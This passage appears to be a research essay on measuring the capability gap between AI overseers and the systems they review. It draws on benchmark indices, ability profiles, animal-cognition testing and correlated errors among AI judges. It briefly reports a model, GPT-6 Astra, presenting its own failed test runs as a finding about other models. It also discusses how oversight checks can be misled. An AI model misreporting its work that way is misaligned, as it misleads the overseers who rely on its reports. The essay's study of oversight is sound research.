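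After the first component was removed, the correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −0.24, but this is weak evidence for Krakauer's view that specialisation is hidden beneath the general factor. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 whatever the data. The pattern among these correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

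*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used many more models, over 4,000 from a public leaderboard for open models. It compared six structures by how well each predicted answers held back from the analysis and reproduced the correlations between questions. On a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one general factor alone scored 0.90, and a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six unrelated factors also scored 0.95, but reproduced the correlations less accurately. The general factor is therefore a real statistical pattern, but it leaves out something that each benchmark measures separately.

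Many of the 4,000 models are modified versions of a few base models, so the sample contains fewer than 4,000 independent cases. Comparative psychologists have the same problem with related species. If ten species inherited a good memory from one ancestor, together they provide only one piece of evidence about memory.

Factor analyses have also found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with Ilić, who found one in the same year. A factor analysis can find only abilities that its tests measure and that vary among its subjects, so the result can change with the choice of models or benchmarks.

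### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks reach their ceiling. A simple average would therefore compare scores from different exams. The index instead borrows item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

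$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks.

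The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other score relative to those two. In principle, ten points represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale, but Lewis objects that, as with IQ, modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps.

Even if the index is right, the same difference in score can improve performance more on one task than on another. ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. A model whose index score rises from 145 to 150 should improve from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML.

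Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that the index assumes models have one underlying capability, so the index cannot prove that they do. The single number does reproduce most of the actual scores well, which supports the assumption. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but it was built from those scores, and predicting results on other work is harder.

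### A test on real work

Epoch AI has tested AI models on tasks from its own office. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, building an interactive data tool and planning a research project. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt per task, without help. Staff graded the work against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague.

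In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. The paper warns that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about those models.

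Newer versions took the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, with Fable 5.2 at 174, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the work tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In October, the two leaders had tied on the work tasks, while GPT-6 Astra led the index 169 to 166. The index did not predict how the leading models would compare at work in either month.

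One pair of models can't refute a correlation. The work test also has only 11 equally weighted tasks, so a model that averages 65% loses about six points if it scores zero on a task where it would normally score 65%. Some of the 17 points may be luck of this kind. The index may also be more accurate for models that are further apart, since the October test found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even on well-defined tasks.

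Epoch's test also covers only office work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, despite doing badly at software engineering. Epoch's test ranked these two models in the opposite order. The reversal is much easier to explain if the models have different strengths than if one is simply more capable.

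### Profiles of abilities

The alternative is to give each system a profile, with one score per ability. Epoch AI publishes a simple version, with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because each domain score follows the pace of the general index, the scores can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

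Even in this short profile, the direction of a capability gap can depend on which score is used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. These are two or three points below the October figures because Epoch AI's estimates change as it adds data. If Fable 5.1 oversaw GPT-6 Astra, the overseer would be slightly weaker on the general index. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, so the overseer would be ahead when reviewing code.

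Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed a much finer profile in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model rates every question in a large collection on every scale, following written instructions. The researchers test an AI system on the questions and measure how its success rate falls as one demand rises. The system's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

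Unlike factor analysis, this method does not need a population of models, and adding a new model does not change the old models' scores. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a system would answer it correctly. The program was right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The method can also explain failures, for example when a reasoning benchmark requires specialist knowledge that the system lacks.

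People chose the scales, partly based on research on human abilities, and the *ADELE technical blog* notes that AI may need a different range of tests than people do. Errors by the model that rates the questions also affect every profile.

A profile also doesn't guarantee a ranking. One system is ahead of another under any weighting of abilities only if it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. Otherwise the order depends on how much weight each ability gets, and those weights must be based on the job.

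### What an overseer can do with a single number

A single number works well for comparing models when the differences are large. GPT-5 is 20 index points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The formula predicts that GPT-5 will score 59% on WeirdML and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23%. On ARC-AGI, it predicts 72% and 4%. The size of the lead varies, but GPT-5 is clearly ahead on both benchmarks. A company with thirty candidate overseers could reasonably use the index to discard the weakest twenty before testing the rest on its own work. The index is also useful for tracking progress over years, whereas models would reach the maximum score on any single benchmark in that time.

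The index is a poor basis for choosing an overseer from systems that are a few points apart, as the results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra show. It may also mislead when the task differs from the benchmarks, or when a developer has trained a model to do well on them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that such training can make the index overestimate a model. It adds that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. Choosing by the index could therefore exclude an excellent reviewer of security code.

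A single scale fits human overseers worst. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places people and AI models on one axis but calls this "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. A single difficulty score per benchmark can't represent both groups, so the analysis then uses four axes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Fable 5.2 as "jagged", often expert but well behind people in some areas. A person may therefore be able to judge part of such a model's work well but be unable to follow the rest.

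An average score is least informative when a job needs several abilities at once. Someone who reviews encryption software, for example, has to read code and understand cryptography. A reviewer who is brilliant at reading code and ignorant of cryptography may have the same average as one who is competent at both, but is more likely to approve a cipher that is easy to break.

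## How the choice of tasks creates or hides a gap

Indices and profiles both depend on the tasks behind their scores, and a badly chosen task can make a gap appear or disappear. A well-documented example from comparative psychology is a simple test that uses a transparent tube. Since 2014, research groups have given this test to apes, crows, songbirds, cats and parrots, and small changes in the apparatus or the scoring have moved animals a long way up or down the ranking.

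### The cylinder and A-not-B tasks

In the cylinder task, an experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube, and the animal learns to fetch it from one of the open ends. Once the animal does this reliably, the experimenter swaps in a transparent tube of the same size, so the animal sees the food in front of it. The animal passes a trial if it goes round to an open end and fails if it bumps into the wall first. Its score is the percentage of ten trials it passes.

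The A-not-B task began as Jean Piaget's test for infants. In the version for animals, the animal finds food under container A several times in a row. The experimenter then moves the food to container B while the animal watches. An animal that still searches under A has made an error.

In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues used both tasks to measure self-control, meaning the ability to hold back a tempting but counterproductive action. They tested 567 animals from 36 species with the same procedures, a big improvement on comparing results from laboratories that each used their own method. The great apes did best on the cylinder task. Across species, absolute brain volume predicted scores better than brain volume relative to body size. On the A-not-B task, the relationship was weak until the researchers left out the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain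 and the lowest score.

The cylinder scores were also reliable. Different researchers had tested five of the species at more than one site, and their results correlated at 0.95. But a test can give consistent results and still measure something other than self-control.

### Crows, songbirds, cats and parrots

Only seven of the 36 species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, added three species from the crow family. Five ravens passed every trial, as chimpanzees had. Ten jackdaws averaged 97% and ten New Caledonian crows 92%, while gorillas had scored 94%. A gorilla's brain is about 94 times the size of a jackdaw's. Among the birds, those with larger brains still did better, so brain size may predict scores within a group of related animals but not across all species.

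Great tits are songbirds that weigh about 18 grams and have a brain around 3% the size of a raven's. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) found that great tits averaged 80% if they had lived with a transparent cylinder in their cage for two days before training, and 61% if they had not. A flat transparent wall in the cage made no difference. Some of the low scores in the 2014 study may have a similar cause. Kabadayi and colleagues looked at its results trial by trial and found that four of the seven bird species had improved over the ten trials, as they would if they were still learning how transparent plastic behaves.

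Cats' results changed even more with the task. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, tested the same eight pet cats on four cylinders. The cats passed 98.75% of trials with a large glass cylinder, a score only chimpanzees, orangutans and ravens had beaten. With a small plastic one they passed 73.75%, below macaques, dogs and wolves. Tiredness or boredom doesn't explain the difference, because the large plastic cylinder came last and the cats still passed 97.5% of those trials.

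Bobrowicz and Osvath then varied each part of the apparatus separately. When the food touched a flat transparent barrier, the cats passed 47% or 63% of trials, depending on the barrier's length. When the food was 4.5 cm behind the barrier, they passed at least 95%. Wider side openings also helped. A cylinder of one standard size would therefore be harder for some species than for others, just because of the shape of their heads and paws.

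*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues, 2017) reports that four parrot species averaged only 45%, although parrots do well on many other cognitive tests. Video showed some birds touching the cylinder well away from the food, perhaps to explore it. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food as errors, the average rose to 57%. African grey parrots' scores hardly changed, but great green macaws' scores rose from 59% to 77%. The macaws were also nearly perfect by the sixth trial, so an average over ten trials partly measures how fast a species learns the task, not only how well it holds back.

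| Animals | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Great tits | 61%, no earlier experience of a transparent cylinder | 80%, two days with one in the cage |
| Cats | 74%, small plastic cylinder | 99%, large glass cylinder |
| Great green macaws | 59%, every touch is an error | 77%, only touches aimed at the food are errors |

The differences in the table are 18 to 25 percentage points, and none of them comes from a difference in species. For comparison, the gap between chimpanzees and rhesus macaques in the 2014 study was 20 points.

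### What counts as chance

The A-not-B task also had problems. Each animal had a single test trial. The task used three containers in a row, and the middle one never held food. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) object that MacLean and colleagues apparently counted a search in the middle container as a failure of self-control, although the animals had formed no habit of looking there.

The middle container also makes it unclear what score an animal would get by guessing. Suppose 40% of a species choose B. If animals that are guessing pick each of the three containers equally often, chance is 33% and the species did slightly better. If they ignore the container that never held food, chance is 50%, and 40% means that the species tends to go back to A, which is the error the task is supposed to detect.

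Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed the data with both values for chance. Monkeys and apes beat chance either way. No other group was reliably above 33%, and against 50% the non-primates seemed to keep choosing the first container. Dunbar and Shultz conclude that this kind of self-control is unique to monkeys and apes. The evidence that the other groups lack it is thin, since each contains only a few species, and a small sample can easily fail to beat chance even when the ability is present.

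They also argue that tests of inhibition don't measure a single ability, because scores on different tests mostly didn't correlate across species. This evidence is also weak, because the comparisons covered only four to seven species. Even with seven species and the one-sided test they used, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. MacLean and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.53 between their two tasks across 23 species. A correlation of that size would usually not be significant with seven or fewer species.

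Researchers also disagree about what to call the ability. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, uses the term only for passing up a worse reward that is available now for a better one that takes more time or effort. Neither task offers such a choice, so in Beran's view both measure behavioural inhibition, a broader category. Dunbar and Shultz accept the A-not-B task as a test of self-control but think the cylinder task is closer to a test of causal reasoning. A reader who sees only a self-control score of 74% can't tell which of these abilities it measures, or how large the cylinder was.

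### Learning sets and the senses

Harry Harlow's monkeys, which became very good at finding food under one of two objects, had formed what psychologists call a *learning set*, a rule that works for any pair of objects. They chose the same object again if it had food under it, and otherwise switched. The first trial with each new pair is a guess, so the score on second trials seemed a good way to compare species. In a comparison that J. M. Warren published in 1965, rhesus monkeys improved fastest, followed by squirrel monkeys and then cats. Rats still scored close to chance after hundreds of pairs.

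Nearly all of these problems were visual. Rats see poorly but have an excellent sense of smell, and in 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave them pairs of odours to choose between. The rats improved sharply from one problem to the next and soon made few errors. Ian Reid and Richard Morris later questioned whether the rats had learned the general rule or were just very quick to learn about each new smell. Even if Reid and Morris are right, the visual ranking reflected eyesight as well as learning, and much of the gap between rats and monkeys depended on which sense the experimenter chose to test.

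### How a subject passes or fails

A horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems. He could do it even when his trainer was away, and a commission decided in 1904 that the ability was genuine. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression. More arithmetic problems of the same kind would not have revealed this, because he would have kept scoring well on them.

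Pigeons can solve the same task in two ways. In an experiment by Bodily, Katz and Wright, a pigeon saw a picture and then had to pick the matching one. Pigeons memorised the correct responses when the bank held 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when it held up to 768. Pigeons using either method look equally capable on familiar pictures, but only those using the rule can match new ones.

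Failure is just as ambiguous. In early studies, dogs did badly when an experimenter hid a reward in a container and moved the container out of sight, so researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of an object after it disappears. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) explains that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. Other tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

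Alex Taylor and colleagues propose *signature testing*, the study of errors, limits and biases. A signature is a pattern of these that one way of solving a task would produce and another would not. For example, a person who adds numbers by counting on their fingers gets slower as the numbers grow, while someone who has memorised the sums does not. If two subjects have the same score but different signatures, they are probably solving the task differently, and a tester has some basis for predicting where each will fail next.

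Similar ideas have reached AI research. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take five principles from the study of animals:

1. Look for other explanations of a success and design controls that would expose them.
2. Vary the materials, to check that the ability isn't tied to one set.
3. Study the kinds of failure as well as their number.
4. Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about the mechanism behind it.
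5. Adapt the test to the subject, so that irrelevant obstacles don't cause a failure.

Rane and colleagues applied the principles to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, by testing whether it could infer "A is bigger than C" from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", a step called transitive inference. With three items, GPT-4o was always right. In a longer version, the prompt gave six comparisons that linked seven items into a chain, and the model had to compare every possible pair. It scored 97% when the items were animals in their true order of size and 92% when they were random strings of characters. When the prompt reversed the order of the animals, so that the smallest counted as the biggest, accuracy fell to 78%. The logic was identical in all three cases, so knowledge about real animals must have interfered.

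The second experiment copied a procedure used with animals. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether its choice was "correct". The seven words had a hidden order, and the higher of two neighbours was always correct. The model learned the neighbouring pairs within five trials. On new pairs, such as the second word against the sixth, it scored 40%, about what guessing would produce.

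Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. The second experiment is weaker evidence for this than the first. The first experiment's prompts stated the relation between the items, but in the second the model had to discover from feedback that the items had an order. It may have failed to notice the order, which wouldn't show that it can't reason with one.

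In the first experiment, GPT-4o was more accurate on pairs that were far apart in the chain, as people, pigeons and macaques are. A system that worked through the chain one link at a time should be less accurate on distant pairs, because they take more steps and each step can go wrong. This suggests that the model was instead using something like a rough position for each item. The pattern of errors is a signature in Taylor's sense, and an overall accuracy figure would not have shown it.

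Voudouris and colleagues stress that testers can underestimate or overestimate a system's abilities. Language models have done badly at adding large numbers partly because they process text in chunks, which can split two numbers at different places. Chunking the digits from right to left improves the results a lot, so the original failures were weak evidence about the models' ability to do arithmetic. Conversely, image-recognition systems have matched people's accuracy while relying largely on texture and other surface features, and changes too small for a person to see can make them fail.

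Mitchell lists six principles that overlap heavily with those of Rane and colleagues, and also warns researchers about their tendency to see human qualities in machines. Mitchell's group tested several AI models on ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid, and asked for the rule as well as the grid. When people produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the AI models. The models received each grid as an array of numbers that stood for colours, and some of their rules referred to the size of the numbers, which is irrelevant to the puzzle.

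A model's stated rule is only indirect evidence of how it found its answer. Mitchell replies that the rules almost always fitted the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. Mitchell also writes that benchmark results rarely predict what a model can do in the real world. That seems too strong for large differences between models, which a general index predicts quite well, but it fits the reversals among leading models on real office work.

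### Which tasks an overseer has to handle

Most AI benchmarks consist of questions that people wrote because people find them hard. An overseer's work also includes tasks that nobody would put in an exam. For example, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed test runs as a finding about other models. A careful new employee would probably have caught this mistake, but nobody could have predicted it from the model's score in advanced mathematics.

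The form of the material also matters, much as it did for the rats. The models in Mitchell's study did far better when grids were written as numbers than when the same grids were shown as images. With images, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the dimensions of the grid wrong. Similarly, an AI overseer that checks web pages may be nearly as capable as the system that wrote them when it reads the code, but far less capable when it works from screenshots. A text benchmark would measure only the first of these two capability gaps.

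The Clever Hans problem can also affect tests of reviewers. Testers often plant bugs to measure how many an AI overseer catches. Planted bugs may have features that real ones lack, such as a single altered line in otherwise polished code, and the overseer could respond to those features rather than to the bugs themselves. As a control based on Pfungst's method, testers can make equally conspicuous but harmless edits to other programs and see whether the overseer flags them too.

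### Overseers that share the system's mistakes

Suppose an overseer and a system each answer 90% of questions correctly. The capability gap is zero, but the overseer's usefulness depends on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, the overseer correctly answers 90% of the questions the system gets wrong, but if they make exactly the same errors, the overseer can't correct any of them.

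Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure of this overlap in 2020, called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with 90% accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Without correcting for $c_{\text{exp}}$, any two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right.

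| System's errors that the overseer also makes | Questions both get wrong | $k$ | System's errors the overseer could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 1 | none |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine the measure for multiple-choice questions. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. But an overseer who believes the answer is C will still object when the system answers B, even if the truth is D. Their version, called CAPA, counts this as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so that two models that are both nearly undecided don't look like opposites when they lean different ways. Observed agreement becomes the average, over all questions, of

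$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the two models give to option $o$. The rest of the formula has the same form as before.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which might by itself make a model resemble a good judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a key, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

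They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If this continues, AI overseers will become more alike just as people come to depend on them more. However, the trend could also come from errors in the answer key. Where the key is wrong, capable models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the measure will count this as a shared mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between general language models and specialised decision models, but its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement between the human raters.

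Similarity also affects training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models tended to gain more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. A weaker overseer can apparently help train a stronger system if it knows things the stronger system doesn't.

An AI judge that relies on its own answers will also mismeasure the gap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrate models more accurate than themselves. A judge that is right 80% of the time and marks answers correct only when they match its own would give a perfect system 80% and itself 100%, so the more capable system would score 20 points lower.

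More judges help less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same result. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $r$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

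$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For $n = 10$ and $r = 0.21$ this is 3.5. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 4.6 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 4.8. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which mistakes the judges share before relying on their votes.

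### Sampling from the work itself

The most direct way to avoid a misleading benchmark is to draw the test from the decisions the overseer will make. Suppose a company's AI system writes 10,000 code changes a month, of which 9,000 are routine, 900 handle customer data and 100 affect encryption. A random sample of 200 would contain about two encryption changes, too few to learn much from. The company can instead sample at random within each group, taking, for example, 80 routine changes, 60 that handle customer data and 60 that affect encryption.

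It then has to undo the distortion. If the overseer judges 95%, 85% and 60% of the three groups correctly, its raw score on the sample is 81.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the real work gives

$$0.90 \times 95\% + 0.09 \times 85\% + 0.01 \times 60\% \approx 94\%$$

The second figure is the better estimate of how often the overseer is right in an ordinary month. But neither figure should replace the separate scores, because one mistake about encryption may do more harm than a hundred routine mistakes.

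The company also has to add known faults to the sample, because if only 1% of changes contain a serious fault, an overseer that approves everything is right 99% of the time. It then has to report the share of faults caught separately from the share of good changes wrongly rejected. Some faults can come from past incidents, but those are all faults that somebody eventually noticed. Planted faults can be subtler, but they may look planted, so it is worth using both kinds and comparing the results. The number of faults also matters, because an overseer that catches all 60 of 60 could still be missing nearly 5% of such faults in the long run, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

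The correct verdicts should come from people who have much more time than the overseer normally gets. The investigations that Buck Shlegeris describes would be too expensive for 10,000 changes but may be possible for 200. The overseer should work under its usual conditions, with the same tools and time per change. For each change, the company should record the overseer's verdict, the system's verdict and what kind of mistake, if any, each made. It can then calculate the error overlap as well as the gap.

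Some of the changes should appear twice, with an irrelevant difference such as new variable names or a less confident description. If the verdict changes, the overseer was responding to something other than the code. When the company adopts a new system, it needs a new sample, because the old one contains the previous system's mistakes.

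## Motivation and other testing conditions

Even when the tasks are a representative sample, the conditions of testing can affect how well a subject does. A reviewer with two free hours will catch faults that the same reviewer misses after a long day, and a monkey that has just eaten may not bother to work for a raisin. In *The Evolution of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 1965), the psychologist M. E. Bitterman called such influences *contextual variables*. His examples were "sensory demand, motor demand, degree of hunger, or attractiveness of reward". In one kind of experiment, an animal learned which of two options brought food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switched the food between them. Rats got better at coping with the switches, but fish did not. The fish might have lacked an ability, or a contextual variable might have differed between the two species.

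Bitterman believed that some differences between species were real, and were differences of kind as well as degree. But he later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve at repeated switches.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is an assumption of no difference, which researchers keep until the evidence forces them to give it up. Euan Macphail proposed one about intelligence in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) and defended it in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987). It covers all vertebrates except humans, whom Macphail set apart because they have language. The argument runs as follows:

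1. To show that one species is more intelligent than another, researchers need a task that the second species fails or does worse on. A chimpanzee's success says nothing about pigeons until somebody has tested pigeons.
2. The failure could come from a contextual variable. Species certainly differ in eyesight, limbs and appetite, whereas the existence of differences in intellect is the very point in dispute.
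3. There is no finite list of variables that might matter, so nobody can rule them all out.
4. Therefore no experiment has yet established a difference in intelligence, and the null hypothesis stands.

Macphail applied this to both qualitative differences, where one species has a mental mechanism that the other lacks, and quantitative differences, where both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently.

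The hypothesis had at least one striking success. A radial maze has several arms with food at the end of each, and an efficient animal visits every arm only once. In 1981 Bond and colleagues reported that pigeons were worse at this than rats. Macphail suspected that the testing conditions were responsible and advised against drawing conclusions about pigeons. Roberts and Van Veldhuizen made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and reported in 1985 that their pigeons had done as well as the rats in the earlier experiment.

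Macphail's conclusion is the weak point, because a difference could exist even though nobody has shown one. The physiologist Horace Barlow made this objection in a commentary printed with Macphail's article. Macphail sometimes asserted that there is no difference, but he also conceded that there was far too little evidence to adopt that claim with confidence.

### Replies to Macphail

Many people first object that the hypothesis is untestable, because a defender can explain away every failure. Donald Dewsbury, another commentator, added that Macphail had neither defined intelligence nor shown how to measure it. Macphail did say that a series of failures by one species would count as evidence if the experimenter systematically varied the conditions. That makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but he gave no rule for when a series is long enough.

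Macphail and Bitterman disagreed about whether goldfish failed a test because they lacked an ability or because of the testing conditions. When rats that have been running for 256 food pellets suddenly get only 16, they become slower than rats that never got more than 16. Goldfish whose reward drops from 40 worms to 4 don't slow down at all. Macphail pointed out that rats don't always show the effect either, for instance when the reward in a runway is sugar water that becomes weaker. Bitterman answered that goldfish had failed to show it with several foods and several kinds of response. Toads and painted turtles gave results like those of the goldfish, while monkeys, chimpanzees and marsupials showed the effect. Accidental faults in the apparatus would be unlikely to produce failures that follow the family tree, so this pattern is much stronger evidence of a difference in ability than a single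 failed experiment. However, appetite may follow the family tree too, since cold-blooded animals need far less food.

Roger Thomas thought that Macphail's demand for consistent failures was unfair because journals seldom publish failures. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, he describes giving rats 300 problems in which they had to choose the odd one of three stimuli. Each problem lasted five trials. The rats soon beat chance on second trials but never on first trials, when only the idea of oddness could have helped them. Their success on second trials showed that they could perceive the stimuli and make the response, and that they wanted the reward. A journal rejected the study, and one reviewer and the editor mentioned its negative results.

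Thomas's design is clever because each rat serves as its own control. But conditions that are good enough for one trial or task may still hide an ability in another. *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans* (Zentall, 2021) describes pigeons that learned almost nothing about oddness from displays of three colours, yet quickly learned to pick the odd one out of 25. The odd colour stands out among 24 identical ones, and Zentall accepts that the pigeons' success may be a matter of perception more than thought. The new display may therefore have replaced the difficult task with an easier one. Defenders of an animal's ability face this risk whenever they change a test until the animal passes.

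Evolutionary distance provides another argument against Macphail. Bastos and Taylor reason that distant relatives share fewer senses and habits, so if contextual variables cause the differences in scores, those differences should be largest between distant relatives. But lemurs fail to track a hidden object in a moving container, while apes, crows and parrots succeed, even though lemurs are much more closely related to apes than birds are. Lemurs succeed when they can see the object move, so the screens and the reward don't explain their failure. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because the effects of testing conditions needn't increase with evolutionary distance. Apes, crows and parrots all tend to be curious and handle new objects readily, which may make the same apparatus easier for them.

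In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020), Michael Colombo and Damian Scarf accept half of Macphail's hypothesis. They conclude that non-human vertebrates differ quantitatively but not qualitatively. Much of their argument is based on pigeons.

### How pigeons came to match like monkeys

Pigeons in a matching task can memorise the right responses or learn the general rule, as the experiment with banks of pictures showed. In the version Colombo and Scarf discuss, a pigeon sees a sample, such as a circle, between two other stimuli and gets food for choosing the one that matches the sample. A pigeon that has learned the rule from training on a circle and a line should also do well with red and green.

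Chimpanzees and monkeys pass this test. One group of infant chimpanzees needed 816 trials to reach about 85% correct and stayed at that level through the first 24 trials with new stimuli. Early studies of pigeons either found no such transfer or found transfer that could be explained in other ways. For example, pigeons that had learned with red and green did fairly well with yellow and blue, but pigeons tend to see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green.

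A later experiment varied how many times the pigeon had to peck the sample before it could choose. Birds that had to peck 20 times did as well with new stimuli as with the old ones, while birds that pecked once or not at all failed with new stimuli. When all three stimuli appear at once, a pigeon can treat the whole display as one picture and learn which side to peck for each picture. Making the bird peck the sample 20 times before the other two appear encourages it to treat the sample separately.

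Colombo's group was therefore surprised when its own pigeons failed despite the 20 pecks. The group had trained them on two stimuli, whereas the successful pigeons had learned with three. Two stimuli make only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, while three make 12 (three samples, two possible wrong answers for each, and two ways to arrange the right and wrong answers). When the group trained other pigeons with three stimuli and 20 pecks, those pigeons transferred the rule about as well as monkeys.

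Like the monkeys, the pigeons could apply the rule to a new colour and a new shape, but not to two new shapes. This shared failure is better evidence than their shared success that the two species solve the task in the same way.

Monkeys succeed with one response to the sample and two training stimuli. Pigeons failed with 20 pecks and two stimuli, and with one peck and three stimuli. They needed both 20 pecks and three stimuli, so an experimenter who changed one condition at a time would have missed the ability.

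Colombo and Scarf argue that species differ in "intelligence" mainly in how much experimenters must adjust the testing conditions before an ability appears. This is a sensible way to describe flexibility, but it is hard to turn into a measurement, because the number of adjustments a species needs may partly reflect how different it is from the experimenter. People invented the task, and monkeys may need fewer adjustments because they have eyes and hands like ours.

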